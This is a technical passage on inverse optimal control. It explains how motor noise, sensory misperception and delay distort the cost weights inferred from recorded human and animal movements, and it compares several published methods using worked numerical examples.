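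The fitted model still matches the recorded averages of squared miss and effort, as the method requires. At s = 0.1, the average squared miss is 0.032 in both cases. In the recorded reaches, 0.012 of this comes from stopping short and 0.020 from scatter, while in the fitted model these amounts are reversed. An analyst who checks only these two averages will find nothing wrong, but comparing the average reach (0.889 recorded, 0.857 fitted) would reveal the problem.

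Whether this matters depends on what the analyst wants the weights for. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step flights in which they had added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. A rival method that assumed the flights were exactly optimal learned a poor controller. The maximum entropy controller did better than the noisy flights, and Ziebart and colleagues show that, with quadratic costs, it will always do at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. The two-step reach gives a similar result. At s = 0.1, the best plan for the inferred weights has a true cost of 0.1122, against 0.1111 for the true optimum and an average of 0.136 for the noisy demonstrations. Inferring a ratio that is a quarter too low therefore raises the imitator's true cost by only 1 per cent, but the same error matters much more to a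 researcher who wants to know how much a patient dislikes effort.

Ziebart and colleagues advise treating the utilities in their model as quantities for calculating the probabilities of decisions. They also prove that the method minimises the worst-case error of its probabilistic predictions. These points support using the method to forecast behaviour, but don't imply that the weights measure preferences.

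### The local likelihood

For most movements the normaliser Z is hard to compute, since it covers every trajectory the demonstrator might have taken. Levine and Koltun avoided this by examining the cost only near the recorded movement, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. They replaced the cost around the recorded commands with a quadratic, for which the normaliser has a closed form. Written in terms of costs instead of their rewards, the log-likelihood of a recorded movement with d command values is

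−½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|H| − (d/2)log 2π,

where g is the slope of the total cost at the recorded commands and H is its curvature matrix. The likelihood is high when the recorded movement lies near the bottom of a valley (small g) with steep sides (large H). The method needs the recording to be only locally optimal, and in their tests it recovered rewards from routes that were good locally but poor overall, where earlier methods failed.

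Noise moves the recorded commands away from the minimum of the true cost, so the gradient at those commands is not zero even under the correct weights. For a quadratic cost with Hessian H, the gradient is H times the error, so the gradient term in the log-likelihood becomes −½(error)ᵀH(error). On average, this term penalises curvature in proportion to the variance of the noise. The fit can reduce the penalty by inferring a flatter cost. The log|H| term limits how far this goes, because without it the best fit would set every weight to zero.

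In the two-step reach, the inferred effort weight rises relative to the accuracy weight because of these two terms. Adding one unit to either weight increases the average gradient penalty by 2s², because the noise is equally large in all directions. But the accuracy weight adds curvature only along u₁ + u₂, where the cost is already steep, while the effort weight adds it in every direction, including the shallow one. At the true ratio, a unit of effort weight therefore raises the log|H| term five times as much as a unit of accuracy weight. The noise resembles an effort cost because both are equal in all directions. The approximation is exact for quadratic costs, so it does not contribute to the distortion in the table.

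With other cost shapes, noise can carry a recording so far from the bottom of the valley that the cost curves downward there, and log|H| is undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial curvature to start the search and then gradually remove it. The final weights must still place every recorded movement in a valley, which favours wide valleys when the recordings are scattered.

Their experiments did not test for these distortions. The simulated demonstrations were globally or locally optimal, with no motor noise added. They also learned costs from people driving a simulated car in aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles. Nobody knows the true costs of human drivers, so they could compare only statistics such as average speed and time spent behind other cars. Their method also assumes deterministic dynamics, and they left noisy dynamics to future work.

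### What later methods changed

Most later work made the normaliser easier to compute or the cost function more flexible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes how guided cost learning, a 2016 method, represented the cost with a neural network and estimated the normaliser from sampled trajectories, reweighted to correct for how they were sampled. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) questions the accuracy of the Laplace approximation for complex costs and instead samples trajectories by Langevin dynamics, which combines steps towards lower cost with random steps. *Diversity in Action* (2020) keeps the Laplace approximation and applies it to several interacting agents. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) starts from a two-player form of the problem, in which one player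 adjusts the reward to distinguish the demonstrator from an imitator while the other trains the imitator to increase its reward and entropy. It argues that this nested training is unstable and requires a lot of computation.

All of these methods keep the link between scatter and stakes, so they can compute the two-step estimate more cheaply without making it more accurate. Flexible costs can make it worse. If the cost in the two-step reach may take any shape, the function that best explains the recordings at s = 0.1 is

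50(u₁ − 4/9)² + 50(u₂ − 4/9)².

This cost fits the scatter perfectly but contains no target and no penalty on effort. The demonstrator appears to prefer the command 4/9.

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original form on the grounds that modelling a whole distribution of trajectories handles both imperfect demonstrators and random environments. In the two-step reach, this form yields a usable fit to an imperfect demonstrator, but the weights still reflect the imperfection. Random environments need a different version of the model.

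### When the dynamics are noisy

When chance affects the outcomes of actions, a trajectory depends on both the demonstrator's choices and luck. The usual extension of maximum entropy methods to this case, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also covers, multiplies exp(−cost) by the probability of the random outcomes. This makes low-cost trajectories more likely even when their cost is low only by luck, as if the demonstrator could influence their own muscle errors. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this problem to the choice of entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the random state changes, and the model should maximise only the entropy of the actions. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a model that maximises both may learn to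 seek out places where the environment is especially random, because they provide "bonus entropy".

Ziebart and colleagues' maximum causal entropy model corrects this by making each action depend only on what has already happened. The likelihood of a recording then separates into two factors at each step. The first is the probability of the action given the state, which depends on the cost weights. The second is the probability of the next state given the action, which comes from the known dynamics and does not depend on the weights. The second factor accounts for all the scatter between the command and the movement. If that noise is additive, the Gaussian formula for the commands is the same as before. If it is signal-dependent, it affects the plan through the expected future cost. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal and original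 models are identical when the dynamics have no noise.

A one-step example shows the size of the correction. Suppose a demonstrator's commands have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, as the maximum entropy model predicts for q = 40 and r = 10. The muscles then add an independent error with the same standard deviation, which the analyst knows.

| What the analyst does | q | r | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
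| Uses the causal model with the recorded commands | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Uses the original model with the recorded commands | 13.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Uses the causal model with commands worked out from the movement | 20 | 5 | 4 |

The last row shows the usual situation with people, whose commands the analyst has to reconstruct from the movement. The natural choice is the command that would have produced the observed movement without noise, which here is u = x. Because the reconstructed commands contain the muscles' errors, their variance is twice that of the real ones, and both weights fall by half. Knowing the size of the muscle noise no longer helps, because the reconstruction leaves no difference between command and movement to attribute to that noise. In a two-step reach, the reconstruction also distorts the ratio. If the demonstrator sends exactly 4/9 twice and the muscles add independent errors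 of 0.1, the reconstructed commands are the scattered ones in the earlier table, and the causal model gives a ratio of 3.0.

*Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2015) fits a maximum causal entropy model to hand movements recorded by a depth camera while people did things like pouring cereal. It defines the action as the hand's velocity, computed from the change in position between frames. The aim is to predict where the hand is going, so it is useful for the model to match the observed scatter, whatever caused it. The same cost matrices would be a poor guide to what the people cared about, because the model counts errors from the muscles and the camera as choices.

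*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) measured how large these errors can be. It used simulated reaches with a two-joint arm to compare a causal entropy method, which relied on reconstructed commands, with the paper's own method, whose likelihood has a separate term for each source of noise. The median relative error was 0.93 for the causal entropy method and 0.11 for the paper's method. On three other tasks (walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart), the causal entropy method's error was between 1.99 and 3.82, and the other method's was between 0.12 and 0.41. These figures pool cost weights with noise levels, so they don't show how far off the weights alone were. The causal entropy method also had no model of the demonstrator's imperfect perception, and the simulated data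 came from the kind of demonstrator that the paper's method assumes. Reconstructing the commands therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### What uncorrected errors reveal

Despite these problems, discarding the scatter altogether would be a mistake. Todorov and Jordan found that an optimal controller leaves harmless errors uncorrected, which they call the *minimal intervention principle*, so movements should vary most in the ways that matter least to the task.

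Let v be the expected cost still to come, as a function of the state. A deviation is redundant if it leaves v unchanged. Near the average movement, the change in v is approximately the deviation multiplied by the slope of v at the displaced state. The size of the correction is the product of the same two vectors, weighted by the matrix BZ⁻¹Bᵀ, where Z is the effort matrix plus the noise term. If the slope is zero, the deviation is redundant and the controller does not correct it. The controller resists deviations that raise v, so noise accumulates mainly in directions that do not affect the cost.

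In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two masses started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied widely from trial to trial. When Todorov and Jordan changed the task so that only the midpoint between the masses mattered, the direction of greatest scatter also changed. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets, and its path varied least at those targets. Giving one target a larger weight reduced the scatter there, and people's movements in an experiment closely matched the predicted pattern. The shape of the scatter therefore contains information about the costs.

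Feedback makes the two-step reach less misleading for the same reason. Suppose the demonstrator sees where the hand is after the first command and covers 0.8 of the remaining distance with the second, which is optimal for q/r = 4. If an error makes the first command too strong, the second will be weaker, so errors in their sum partly cancel. The difference between the commands then has about four times the variance of their sum. Without feedback the two variances would be equal, and the maximum entropy model predicts a ratio of nine for the true weights. With feedback, the estimated q/r rises from 3.0 to 3.6 at s = 0.1, and from 2.0 to 3.0 at s = 0.2. The remaining bias comes from noise that the demonstrator has had no chance to correct.

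Noise that the demonstrator has not yet corrected also sets a floor on the variance, which the maximum entropy model lacks. Suppose a hand must stay on a target while fresh noise of variance σ² disturbs it at every step. If the demonstrator corrects 0.8 of each deviation, the long-run variance is 1.04σ². If doubling the accuracy weight raises the correction to 0.89, the variance falls to 1.01σ², a change too small to notice. In the one-step maximum entropy formula, the same change in weights would cut the variance nearly in half. The analyst can therefore use scatter to distinguish a direction that the demonstrator ignores from one that they control, but among tightly controlled directions it mostly measures the noise. To infer preferences from scatter, the analyst needs to know how the noise is distributed across directions.

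Demonstrators may also leave an error uncorrected because they did not notice it, even when it matters to them. Todorov and Jordan's controllers have a similar limit, since they act on noisy sensor readings.

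## How misperception looks like reluctance to correct

A demonstrator responds to an estimate of where the hand and the target are, but the analyst's data contain the true positions or recordings close to them. When the estimate understates an error, the demonstrator corrects less than seems necessary from the data. An analyst who assumes perfect sensing will conclude that the demonstrator dislikes making corrections.

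### The attenuated gain

Suppose something pushes the hand a distance x off course just before the last command. With q = 1 and r = 0.25, a demonstrator who saw x exactly would correct 0.8 of it. This demonstrator instead gets a noisy reading y, equal to x plus a random error with variance σₛ². The Kalman filter combines the reading with a prediction:

estimate = prediction + K(y − prediction).

K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the reading. The prediction here is zero because the demonstrator doesn't know in advance which way the push will go. The best K is P/(P + σₛ²), where P is the variance of the pushes the demonstrator expects. If P is three times σₛ², K is 0.75.

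In the LQG model, the filter and the feedback gain do not depend on each other, so the command is still 0.8 times the estimate. On average the estimate moves only 0.75 times as far as the hand did, so the demonstrator corrects 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the displacement. An analyst who assumes perfect sensing computes r = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, which is 2.7 times the true value.

For any sensory noise, the reported weight (with q = 1) is

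r + (1 + r)σₛ²/P.

A demonstrator who doesn't mind effort at all would still appear to have an effort weight of σₛ²/P, here 0.33. If better lighting halved the standard deviation of the sensory error, the inferred weight would fall from 0.67 to 0.35, as if the demonstrator had become more willing to work.

This bias does not contradict Karg and colleagues' result about average movements, because pushes to the left and to the right cancel in the average, and the weak corrections cancel with them. An analyst who estimates the gain, however, has to relate each correction to its displacement and will run into the bias. (Recording noise can also shrink a measured gain.)

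The filter depends on what the demonstrator believes about the pushes, even if that belief is wrong. If the demonstrator expects pushes half as large as the real ones, K drops to 0.43, the observed gain drops to 0.34, and the reported effort weight rises to 1.9. Experimenters who apply rare, unusually large pushes to measure people's corrections may be creating this mismatch.

### The opposite mistake

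Vision researchers often make the reverse assumption, that people respond fully to whatever they perceive. With an observed gain of 0.6, they would set K to 0.6 and infer that σₛ²/P is 0.67. The true ratio is 0.33, so they would overstate the variance of the sensory noise by a factor of two. An analyst who attributes the low gain to effort does the same calculation, (1 − 0.6)/0.6 = 0.67, but reports the result as an effort weight.

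Delay causes similar confusion. Yeo, Franklin and Wolpert (2016), in *When Optimal Feedback Control Is Not Enough*, cite a delay of about 150 milliseconds before people correct a movement using vision. Suppose the demonstrator sees perfectly but late, so that the first of two commands after a push does nothing and the second corrects 0.8 of the push. A single gain fitted to both commands is 0.4. An analyst who ignores the delay will report either an effort weight of 1.5 or sensory noise with 1.5 times the variance of the pushes, although the demonstrator's effort weight is 0.25 and there is no sensory noise.

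Observing the response over time only partly separates misperception from reluctance to correct. A demonstrator might, for example, follow a moving target with a cursor, at each step updating the estimate of the target's position by a fraction K of the difference between the observed and expected positions, then moving the cursor a fraction L of the perceived gap. If the target jumps, a demonstrator with K = 0.75 and L = 0.8 covers on average 0.60 of the distance after one step and 0.87 after two. A demonstrator with K = 0.8 and L = 0.75 covers the same fractions at every step, because the filter and the controller smooth the jump one after the other and their order doesn't matter. The average response therefore identifies the two values, but not which one reflects perception and which reflects the costs.

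The cursor's scatter can distinguish between explanations that otherwise fit equally well. If the demonstrator knows how the target moves, K = 0.8 implies sensory noise with a standard deviation 16 per cent lower than K = 0.75 does, so the cursor should jitter less. But motor noise also makes the cursor jitter, so the analyst has to model both kinds of noise as well as the costs to use this information.

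### Costs and eyesight in a tracking task

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, did this for people who followed a moving target. Psychophysics measures how precisely people perceive things, traditionally through hundreds of short trials with a yes-or-no or either-or answer. In continuous psychophysics, people instead track a moving stimulus for a few minutes. Bonnen and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and analysed the tracking data with a Kalman filter alone, treating the cursor as a direct display of the person's estimate. Their measures of perceptual uncertainty correlated well with traditional ones but were much larger.

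Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each more general than the last.

| Model | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Noise in seeing the target |
| Optimal actor | Also noise in seeing the cursor and in moving it |
| Bounded actor | Also a cost of moving |
| Subjective actor | Also mistaken beliefs about how the target moves |

The analyst doesn't see the person's estimate, so the likelihood must average over all the estimates the person might have held. The computation tracks the real state and the estimate as a pair, because the next pair depends only on the current one. At each step it predicts the next recorded position and then updates the distribution of possible estimates.

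In simulations, the Kalman filter and the optimal actor both overestimated perceptual uncertainty when the simulated person had a cost of moving. The Kalman filter did worse because its estimate also included the effect of motor noise. The fuller models' estimates scattered around the true value. With two minutes of simulated tracking, the 95 per cent interval for perceptual uncertainty ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Straub and Rothkopf compare this with an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 for 800 traditional trials, which take about 20 minutes.

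Straub and Rothkopf then reanalysed the recordings of Bonnen and colleagues' three participants. Each had tracked a blurry blob moving at random against visual noise and had done a traditional task with the same blobs, which came in six widths to vary the contrast. Across the five higher contrasts, the Kalman filter's estimates of perceptual uncertainty averaged 3.46 times those from the traditional task, and the subjective actor's averaged 2.39 times. At the lowest contrast the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40. The article originally gave ratios of 1.73 and 1.20 for the higher contrasts because the code multiplied the traditional thresholds by √2 instead of dividing, as Straub and Rothkopf explained in *Correction* (2024).

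Adding effort and motor noise removed about 30 per cent of the estimate, which supports the direction of the argument but leaves a large gap unexplained. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up tracking very faint blobs or integrate what they see over a longer time. They also note that traditional tasks often give different results, so the benchmark isn't exact. Delay may also contribute. The four models have no separate term for it, and at the recordings' 60 frames per second, a delay of 150 milliseconds lasts nine frames. Other parts of the model, such as the cost of moving or poor eyesight, then have to account for this lag.

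The subjective actor predicted the recordings much better than the Kalman filter. Straub and Rothkopf correlated the movements of target and cursor at different time lags, and the subjective actor's simulated pattern had a correlation of 0.86 with the real one, against 0.61 for the Kalman filter. The subjective actor was also the best of the four models for all three people after a penalty for its extra flexibility. Two of the three apparently believed that the target's velocity carried over from moment to moment, which it did not.

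The ranking was less uniform in other data. Among three people who tracked a target with a finger, the subjective actor fitted two best and the bounded actor fitted one best. The subjective actor also fitted best in a study in which one person, two macaques and a marmoset followed moving dot patterns with their eyes.

These comparisons test the estimate of perceptual uncertainty better than the estimate of effort costs, because a traditional task measures perceptual uncertainty separately, but nobody separately measured how much participants minded moving the mouse. This matters if the method is to be used on patients. *Study protocol TransTAM*, which plans research on emotional disorders, describes the method as a way to infer people's motor variability, behavioural costs and beliefs, and notes that people with major depression seem to have higher effort costs. If patients and healthy people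 also differ in how fast they respond, a model without delay could attribute part of that difference to costs.

### Nonlinear movements

Separating the filter from the gain and averaging exactly over estimates both rely on linear dynamics and additive Gaussian noise. Jointed arms, and walkers who see a target only as a distance and a bearing, do not meet these conditions. The 2023 method of Straub and colleagues handles them with local approximations. It linearises the dynamics around the recorded movement, computes the best controller for the linearised system, and models the demonstrator's perception with an extended Kalman filter, which linearises in the same way. It also treats the analyst's uncertainty about the demonstrator's estimate as Gaussian.

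The method does not need recorded commands. It reconstructs them only to choose where to linearise, and the likelihood then averages over the possible values of the real commands. A fit took 30 to 150 seconds on one processor core, depending on the task.

The method's median errors range from 11 per cent for reaching to 41 per cent for balancing a pole, based on 100 random sets of parameters per task and 50 simulated movements from each set. If the true effort weight were 0.25, an 11 per cent error would give an estimate of about 0.22 or 0.28, and a 41 per cent error would give about 0.15 or 0.35. Straub and colleagues expect the method to fail when a belief has several peaks, as it would for someone unsure which of two doors is right. They also doubt that it would scale to many unknown parameters, because different combinations may explain the same movement.

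Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an animal acts rationally on a model of the world that may be wrong, and they infer both that model and the animal's rewards. They trained a neural network instead of linearising the control problem. The network takes the parameters as an extra input and learns to choose good actions for every combination of them, so an analyst can try out different demonstrators without solving the control problem again for each. An extended Kalman filter again represents the animal's perception. Because the analyst cannot see the animal's sensory readings, the method draws 50 plausible sequences of them, adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions likely, and repeats.

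Kwon and colleagues tested their method on "catching fireflies", a task that neuroscientists use with animals in virtual reality. A target flashes briefly on the ground, and the animal has to steer to the remembered spot, judging its speed only from the flow of the ground's texture. An animal that stops short may be avoiding effort, or it may think it has already arrived. Kwon and colleagues simulated the animal and used 500 trials of 5 to 15 steps, which real subjects can manage. Their plots show estimates close to the true parameters, but they report no numerical error and compared no other method, so it's hard to say whether theirs is more accurate than the 2023 method. Their method also needs recordings of the commands, which is reasonable when the animal steers with a device whose signal the experimenter can log, but not when the commands are muscle activations.

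Both tests used simulated demonstrators that perceive and act as the methods assume, but real people may not filter optimally. *More Than Irrational* (2025) addresses this by modelling agents with biased beliefs. The forward model in *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions* explains errors in walking to a remembered place by combining uncertainty in perception, memory and movement with behavioural costs, but the paper leaves differences between individuals to future work.

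### Moving in order to see

Demonstrators can also anticipate sensory noise and move in ways that reduce it. In the example of the displaced hand, halving the standard deviation of the sensory error lowers the expected cost from 0.40P to 0.26P. Suppose the demonstrator can halve it by swinging the hand sideways and back, each time by half the typical size of a push. The swing adds 0.125P in effort but lowers the expected cost by 0.14P, so it reduces the total. An analyst who leaves out sensory noise sees a swing that takes effort and brings the hand no closer to the target, and can only explain it by inferring that the demonstrator likes swinging.

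Yeo and colleagues showed that people do something like this. Eight participants held a robotic handle and made 15-centimetre reaches to a central target from 12 directions. They saw a cursor but not their arm. After some ordinary trials, the cursor became visible only when the hand moved in one direction, and it was brighter the faster the hand moved. The cursor was randomly offset from the hand on each trial, so participants could not rely on feeling where the hand was.

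Participants made straight reaches before the cursor first dimmed. Their success then fell sharply and recovered over about 900 trials as their paths became curved. On these curved paths, they first moved in a direction that made the cursor dimmer than on a straight path, then approached the target in a direction that made it brighter. When the target lay directly opposite the visible direction, they overshot it and came back. In the last third of the movement, the cursor's brightness no longer differed significantly between the 12 directions.

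Yeo and colleagues' model penalises only inaccuracy and effort, but its sensory noise depends on how the hand moves. With standard parameter values, not fitted to the data, its paths matched the average human paths with an R² of 0.85. However, people turned abruptly near the end, whereas the model curved smoothly, and the model's paths were generally longer.

The best controller in this model adds a planned component to the usual gain multiplied by the estimated state. This component moves the hand in the direction that makes the cursor visible, which curves reaches at right angles to that direction that would otherwise be straight. No effort or accuracy weight in an ordinary linear-quadratic model can therefore reproduce the curves. To fit them with such a model, an analyst would have to add a feature such as a reward for sideways speed.

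The inferred reward would also change with the visibility of the cursor. In a second experiment, ten people made 21-centimetre reaches from right to left while Yeo and colleagues made the cursor progressively harder to see. The paths curved more each time, but the cursor's peak brightness did not change significantly. An analyst would infer that people increasingly preferred curved paths, when they were trying to get about the same view of the cursor each time. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) addresses the same combination of planned and feedback commands.

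Straub and colleagues tested in simulation whether inverse optimal control can separate the effects of noisy perception from those of the cost function. The simulated agent had to reach a target in a room lit from one place. Its sense of its own position got worse with distance from the light, so it went to the light first and then to the target. The cost function included a term for preferring the light, whose true weight was zero. The 2023 method estimated a weight near zero and about the right sensory noise, whereas the causal entropy method, which has no model of perception, inferred a preference for the bright side of the room.

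A larger test in the same paper's appendix is less favourable to the 2023 method. Across 100 random sets of parameters, the two methods estimated the liking for the light comparably well, although only the 2023 method could estimate the sensory noise. One reason may be that every demonstrator in this test liked the light to some degree, so the misleading case did not arise. Another may be that liking the light barely changes the path of a demonstrator who already visits it to see, so the recordings contain little information about the liking, whatever method the analyst uses.

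Limited perception can even make a demonstrator look less averse to effort. *Frugal inference for control* studies agents whose objective penalizes information processing, which they can reduce by moving more. They use a stronger control gain, which reduces the state's variability or compensates for errors left by less precise inference. If this raised the gain on the estimate from 0.8 to 0.9, an analyst who corrected perfectly for the filter would still infer an effort weight of 0.11 instead of 0.25. A possible remedy is to use the rational inattention models reviewed in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which estimate the information penalty and people's rewards together from their choices.

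## Inferring costs with the noise in the model

Noise and effort affect the data differently, so an analyst who models both can often tell them apart. In the one-step reach with muscle noise of σ = 0.5, the average reach of 0.667 determines only the sum r + qσ² = 0.5. The standard deviation of individual reaches is 0.333. Since this equals σ times the average reach, σ must be 0.333/0.667 = 0.5. Noise therefore accounts for 0.25 of the sum, and the remaining 0.25 is the true effort weight.

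Estimating r takes more data than estimating an average. With 100 reaches, the standard error of the inferred r is about 0.06. With 20 reaches it is about 0.14, which is too large to rule out a demonstrator who doesn't mind effort at all.

The argument also requires all the scatter to come from the muscles. If a camera adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the recorded variance rises from 0.111 to 0.121, and the inferred effort weight drops to 0.23. Adding a second target at twice the distance would separate the camera's errors from the muscle noise. Muscle noise there has four times the variance, while the camera's errors don't change, so the recorded variances at the two targets are 0.121 and 0.454. The difference depends only on the muscles and gives σ = 0.5 again.

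### A likelihood for whole movements

Real reaches have many steps, and the demonstrator senses errors imperfectly and corrects them along the way. Schultheis and colleagues extended the use of both average and spread to this case. Their method searches for the cost weights that make the recorded movements most probable.

The computation starts by solving the demonstrator's problem for the candidate weights. Todorov's algorithm supplies the feedback gain L and the filter K. Substituting the command −L·x̃ into the dynamics shows how the real state x and the estimate x̃ change together:

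x(t+1) = A·x(t) − B·L·x̃(t) + ξ(t) − Σᵢ εᵢ(t)·Cᵢ·L·x̃(t)

x̃(t+1) = K·H·x(t) + (A − B·L − K·H)·x̃(t) + sensory and internal noise.

The matrix H specifies which parts of the state the demonstrator can sense. Internal noise is the random error that Todorov adds to the state estimate.

The analyst records the states x but not the demonstrator's belief x̃. As in the analysis of the tracking task, the method therefore maintains a Gaussian distribution for x̃, with mean μ and covariance Σ, given the states recorded so far.

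At each step, the method predicts the next state and the next estimate jointly from the two equations. With purely additive noise, the prediction would be exactly Gaussian. With signal-dependent noise it is not, because the last term in the first equation multiplies two uncertain quantities, the muscle error ε and the estimate x̃. Schultheis and colleagues therefore approximate the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which is called *moment matching*. Muscle noise then adds Σᵢ CᵢL(Σ + μμᵀ)LᵀCᵢᵀ to the variance of the next state. The sum Σ + μμᵀ is the average square of the estimate, so the predicted noise depends on the size of the command that the analyst expects and on the analyst's uncertainty about it.

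In the example of the displaced hand, suppose pushes have a variance of 1 and sensory noise a variance of 1/3, so that K is 0.75, and the muscles have σ = 0.3. When the analyst records a push of 1, the demonstrator's estimate of it is 0.75 on average, with a variance of 0.19. With an effort weight of 0.25, the final gain is 0.746, so the hand should end up 0.44 from its target. The variance around that prediction is 0.142, of which 0.104 comes from misperception and 0.038 from muscle noise.

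Suppose the hand ends 0.2 away. This step's factor in the likelihood is the density of the predicted Gaussian at 0.2, which is about 1.5 times as high for an effort weight of 0.25 as for one of 0.67. A single movement is therefore weak evidence, but the method multiplies the factors over all steps and recorded movements, so small differences accumulate.

The recording also raises the analyst's best guess of the demonstrator's estimate from 0.75 to 0.99. The hand moved further than expected, most likely because the demonstrator overestimated the push. In a longer movement, this would change the prediction for the next step, because a demonstrator who overestimated the displacement once will probably keep doing so for a while.

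Finding the best weights means repeating these steps for many candidates. Schultheis and colleagues used a gradient-free optimiser because differentiating through Todorov's iterative algorithm is inefficient, and they ran it from ten random starting points to avoid poor local solutions.

### Recordings of position only

Motion capture typically records positions, but the state in these models also includes velocity, force or muscle activation. Schultheis and colleagues therefore add a third equation, in which the recording is a linear function of the real state plus the analyst's own measurement noise. The analyst must then maintain a joint belief about the real state and the demonstrator's estimate of it, and compute the likelihood by comparing predicted recordings with actual ones. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

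This model represents recording noise separately, so that noise doesn't have to be attributed to muscle noise or imprecise control. The analyst still has to specify or estimate how large the recording noise is.

Losing the other measurements makes some weights harder to recover. In simulated reaches, the average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.040 for the effort weight, 0.11 for the weight on final velocity and 0.26 for the weight on final force. If the logarithms are natural, these are errors of about 4, 12 and 30 per cent. With all the states available, the errors for all three weights were between 2 and 3 per cent. Positions simulated with the wrong weights were still distributed much like the original ones, so Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different weights can produce nearly the same positions in this task.

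### Tests on simulated and real movements

Their main test used Todorov's model of a single-joint reach. They simulated 100 movements for each of many combinations of weights and repeated the inference ten times. The overall error was 0.027, far below that of the models without signal-dependent noise. The error was inversely proportional to the number of movements raised to the power 0.78, so about 2.4 times as many movements would halve it.

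The Gaussian approximation caused little error here. Schultheis and colleagues simulated 10,000 reaches and compared the distribution of the simulated trajectories with the approximate one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.0016 with moment matching and 6.05 with constant noise, which made early positions far too variable.

To check that the method did not depend on this one task, they generated 2,000 random control problems, each with two commands and a separate effort weight for each command. The estimates were generally close to the true weights. They also simulated a 20-degree saccade with an existing model of eye movements, using 20 values of the effort weight and 100 repetitions of each. All but a few estimates were again close to the true values.

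In all these simulations, the demonstrator used the same model that the method assumes, and the analyst knew the noise levels. Schultheis and colleagues point out that their likelihood could also be used to estimate noise parameters.

How much a wrong noise level matters depends on the estimator. In the one-step reach with a true σ of 0.3, an analyst who assumes 0.2 and infers the effort weight from the average reach gets 0.30. Maximising the likelihood of the individual reaches gives 0.24. The reaches scatter more than the assumed noise predicts, and because muscle noise grows with the length of the intended reach, the fit accounts for the extra scatter with a longer intended reach and a lower effort weight. Using the spread therefore changes an overestimate of about 20 per cent into an underestimate of 4 per cent. It may not reduce the error as much in longer movements with several kinds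 of noise.

The only test on real movements used a rhesus monkey's reaches from a published data set. Schultheis and colleagues took the horizontal component of reaches to a target on the right, treated velocity and acceleration as unobserved, and fitted the three weights. Movements simulated with the fitted weights looked very similar to the recorded ones. But nobody knows the monkey's true weights, and the noise levels apparently came from Todorov's model of human reaching. If the monkey's muscles were less noisy than that model's, the fitted weights would have shifted to make up for the difference, and the similarity of the movements would not reveal this.

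### Estimating the noise along with the costs

Karg and colleagues addressed the harder problem of estimating the noise and the costs together. They simulated a reach of 10 centimetres in each of two directions. They modelled the hand as a 1-kilogram point mass, with commands passing through a simple model of muscle. The method had to estimate eight cost weights and 16 noise parameters from only the average position and velocity at each moment and the variances around them.

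For each candidate set of parameters, the method solves the demonstrator's problem with Todorov's algorithm and computes the average movement and its variance directly, without simulating individual movements. It then scores how well these match the data, with 1 for a perfect match. Trying every combination of values for the 24 parameters would be impossible, so the method first holds the noise fixed and searches a grid of cost weights, then holds the weights fixed and searches the noise parameters, and repeats the cycle with finer grids.

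The model fit the simulated data very well. Every average and variance scored at least 0.996, except the variance of the horizontal velocity, which scored 0.965. However, the fitted parameters were often far from the true ones.

| Parameter | Relative error (two values where the two directions differ) |
|---|---|
| Muscle noise proportional to the command | 0.03 |
| Effort weight | 0.41 |
| Weight on final force | 0.64 |
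| Weight on final velocity | 3.94 and 0.98 |
| Constant noise in sensing position | 684 and 510 |
| Constant noise in sensing velocity | 24.7 and 0.14 |
| Constant noise in sensing force | 0.56 and 0.25 |
| Sensory noise proportional to the state | 1.78 |

An error of 0.41 would turn an effort weight of 0.25 into 0.15 or 0.35. The inferred final-velocity weight in one direction was almost five times too high. The largest errors were in the estimated noise in the demonstrator's sense of position. For a 10-centimetre movement, the fitted standard deviation in one direction was nearly 14 metres, when the true value was 2 centimetres.

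Karg and colleagues gave the method the exact averages and variances that the model predicts, rather than sampling individual movements, so more data could not have reduced these errors. With a finite number of recordings, the errors would presumably be at least as large.

### Why a good match can hide wrong weights

A parameter is *identifiable* if changing it always changes the data. The overall scale of the cost weights is not identifiable in these models, which is why the errors above are relative to one accuracy weight. When the noise is purely additive, the two directions of the reach are separate problems, so each has its own free scale. When Karg and colleagues fitted such a model, the weights in the second direction at first appeared to be wrong by around 60 per cent, but the errors were 5 per cent or less relative to that direction's own accuracy weight. In their model with signal-dependent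 noise, a command in one direction also produces errors in the other, which ties the two scales together.

Other parameters affect the data, but too little for the analyst to estimate them. In the one-step reach without noise, a demonstrator with r = 0.01 stops 1 per cent short of the target, and one with r = 0.002 stops 0.2 per cent short. A fivefold difference in the weight therefore changes where the hand stops by only 0.8 per cent of the distance. Similarly, if the demonstrator already nearly comes to rest, a much larger weight on final velocity makes little difference to the movement.

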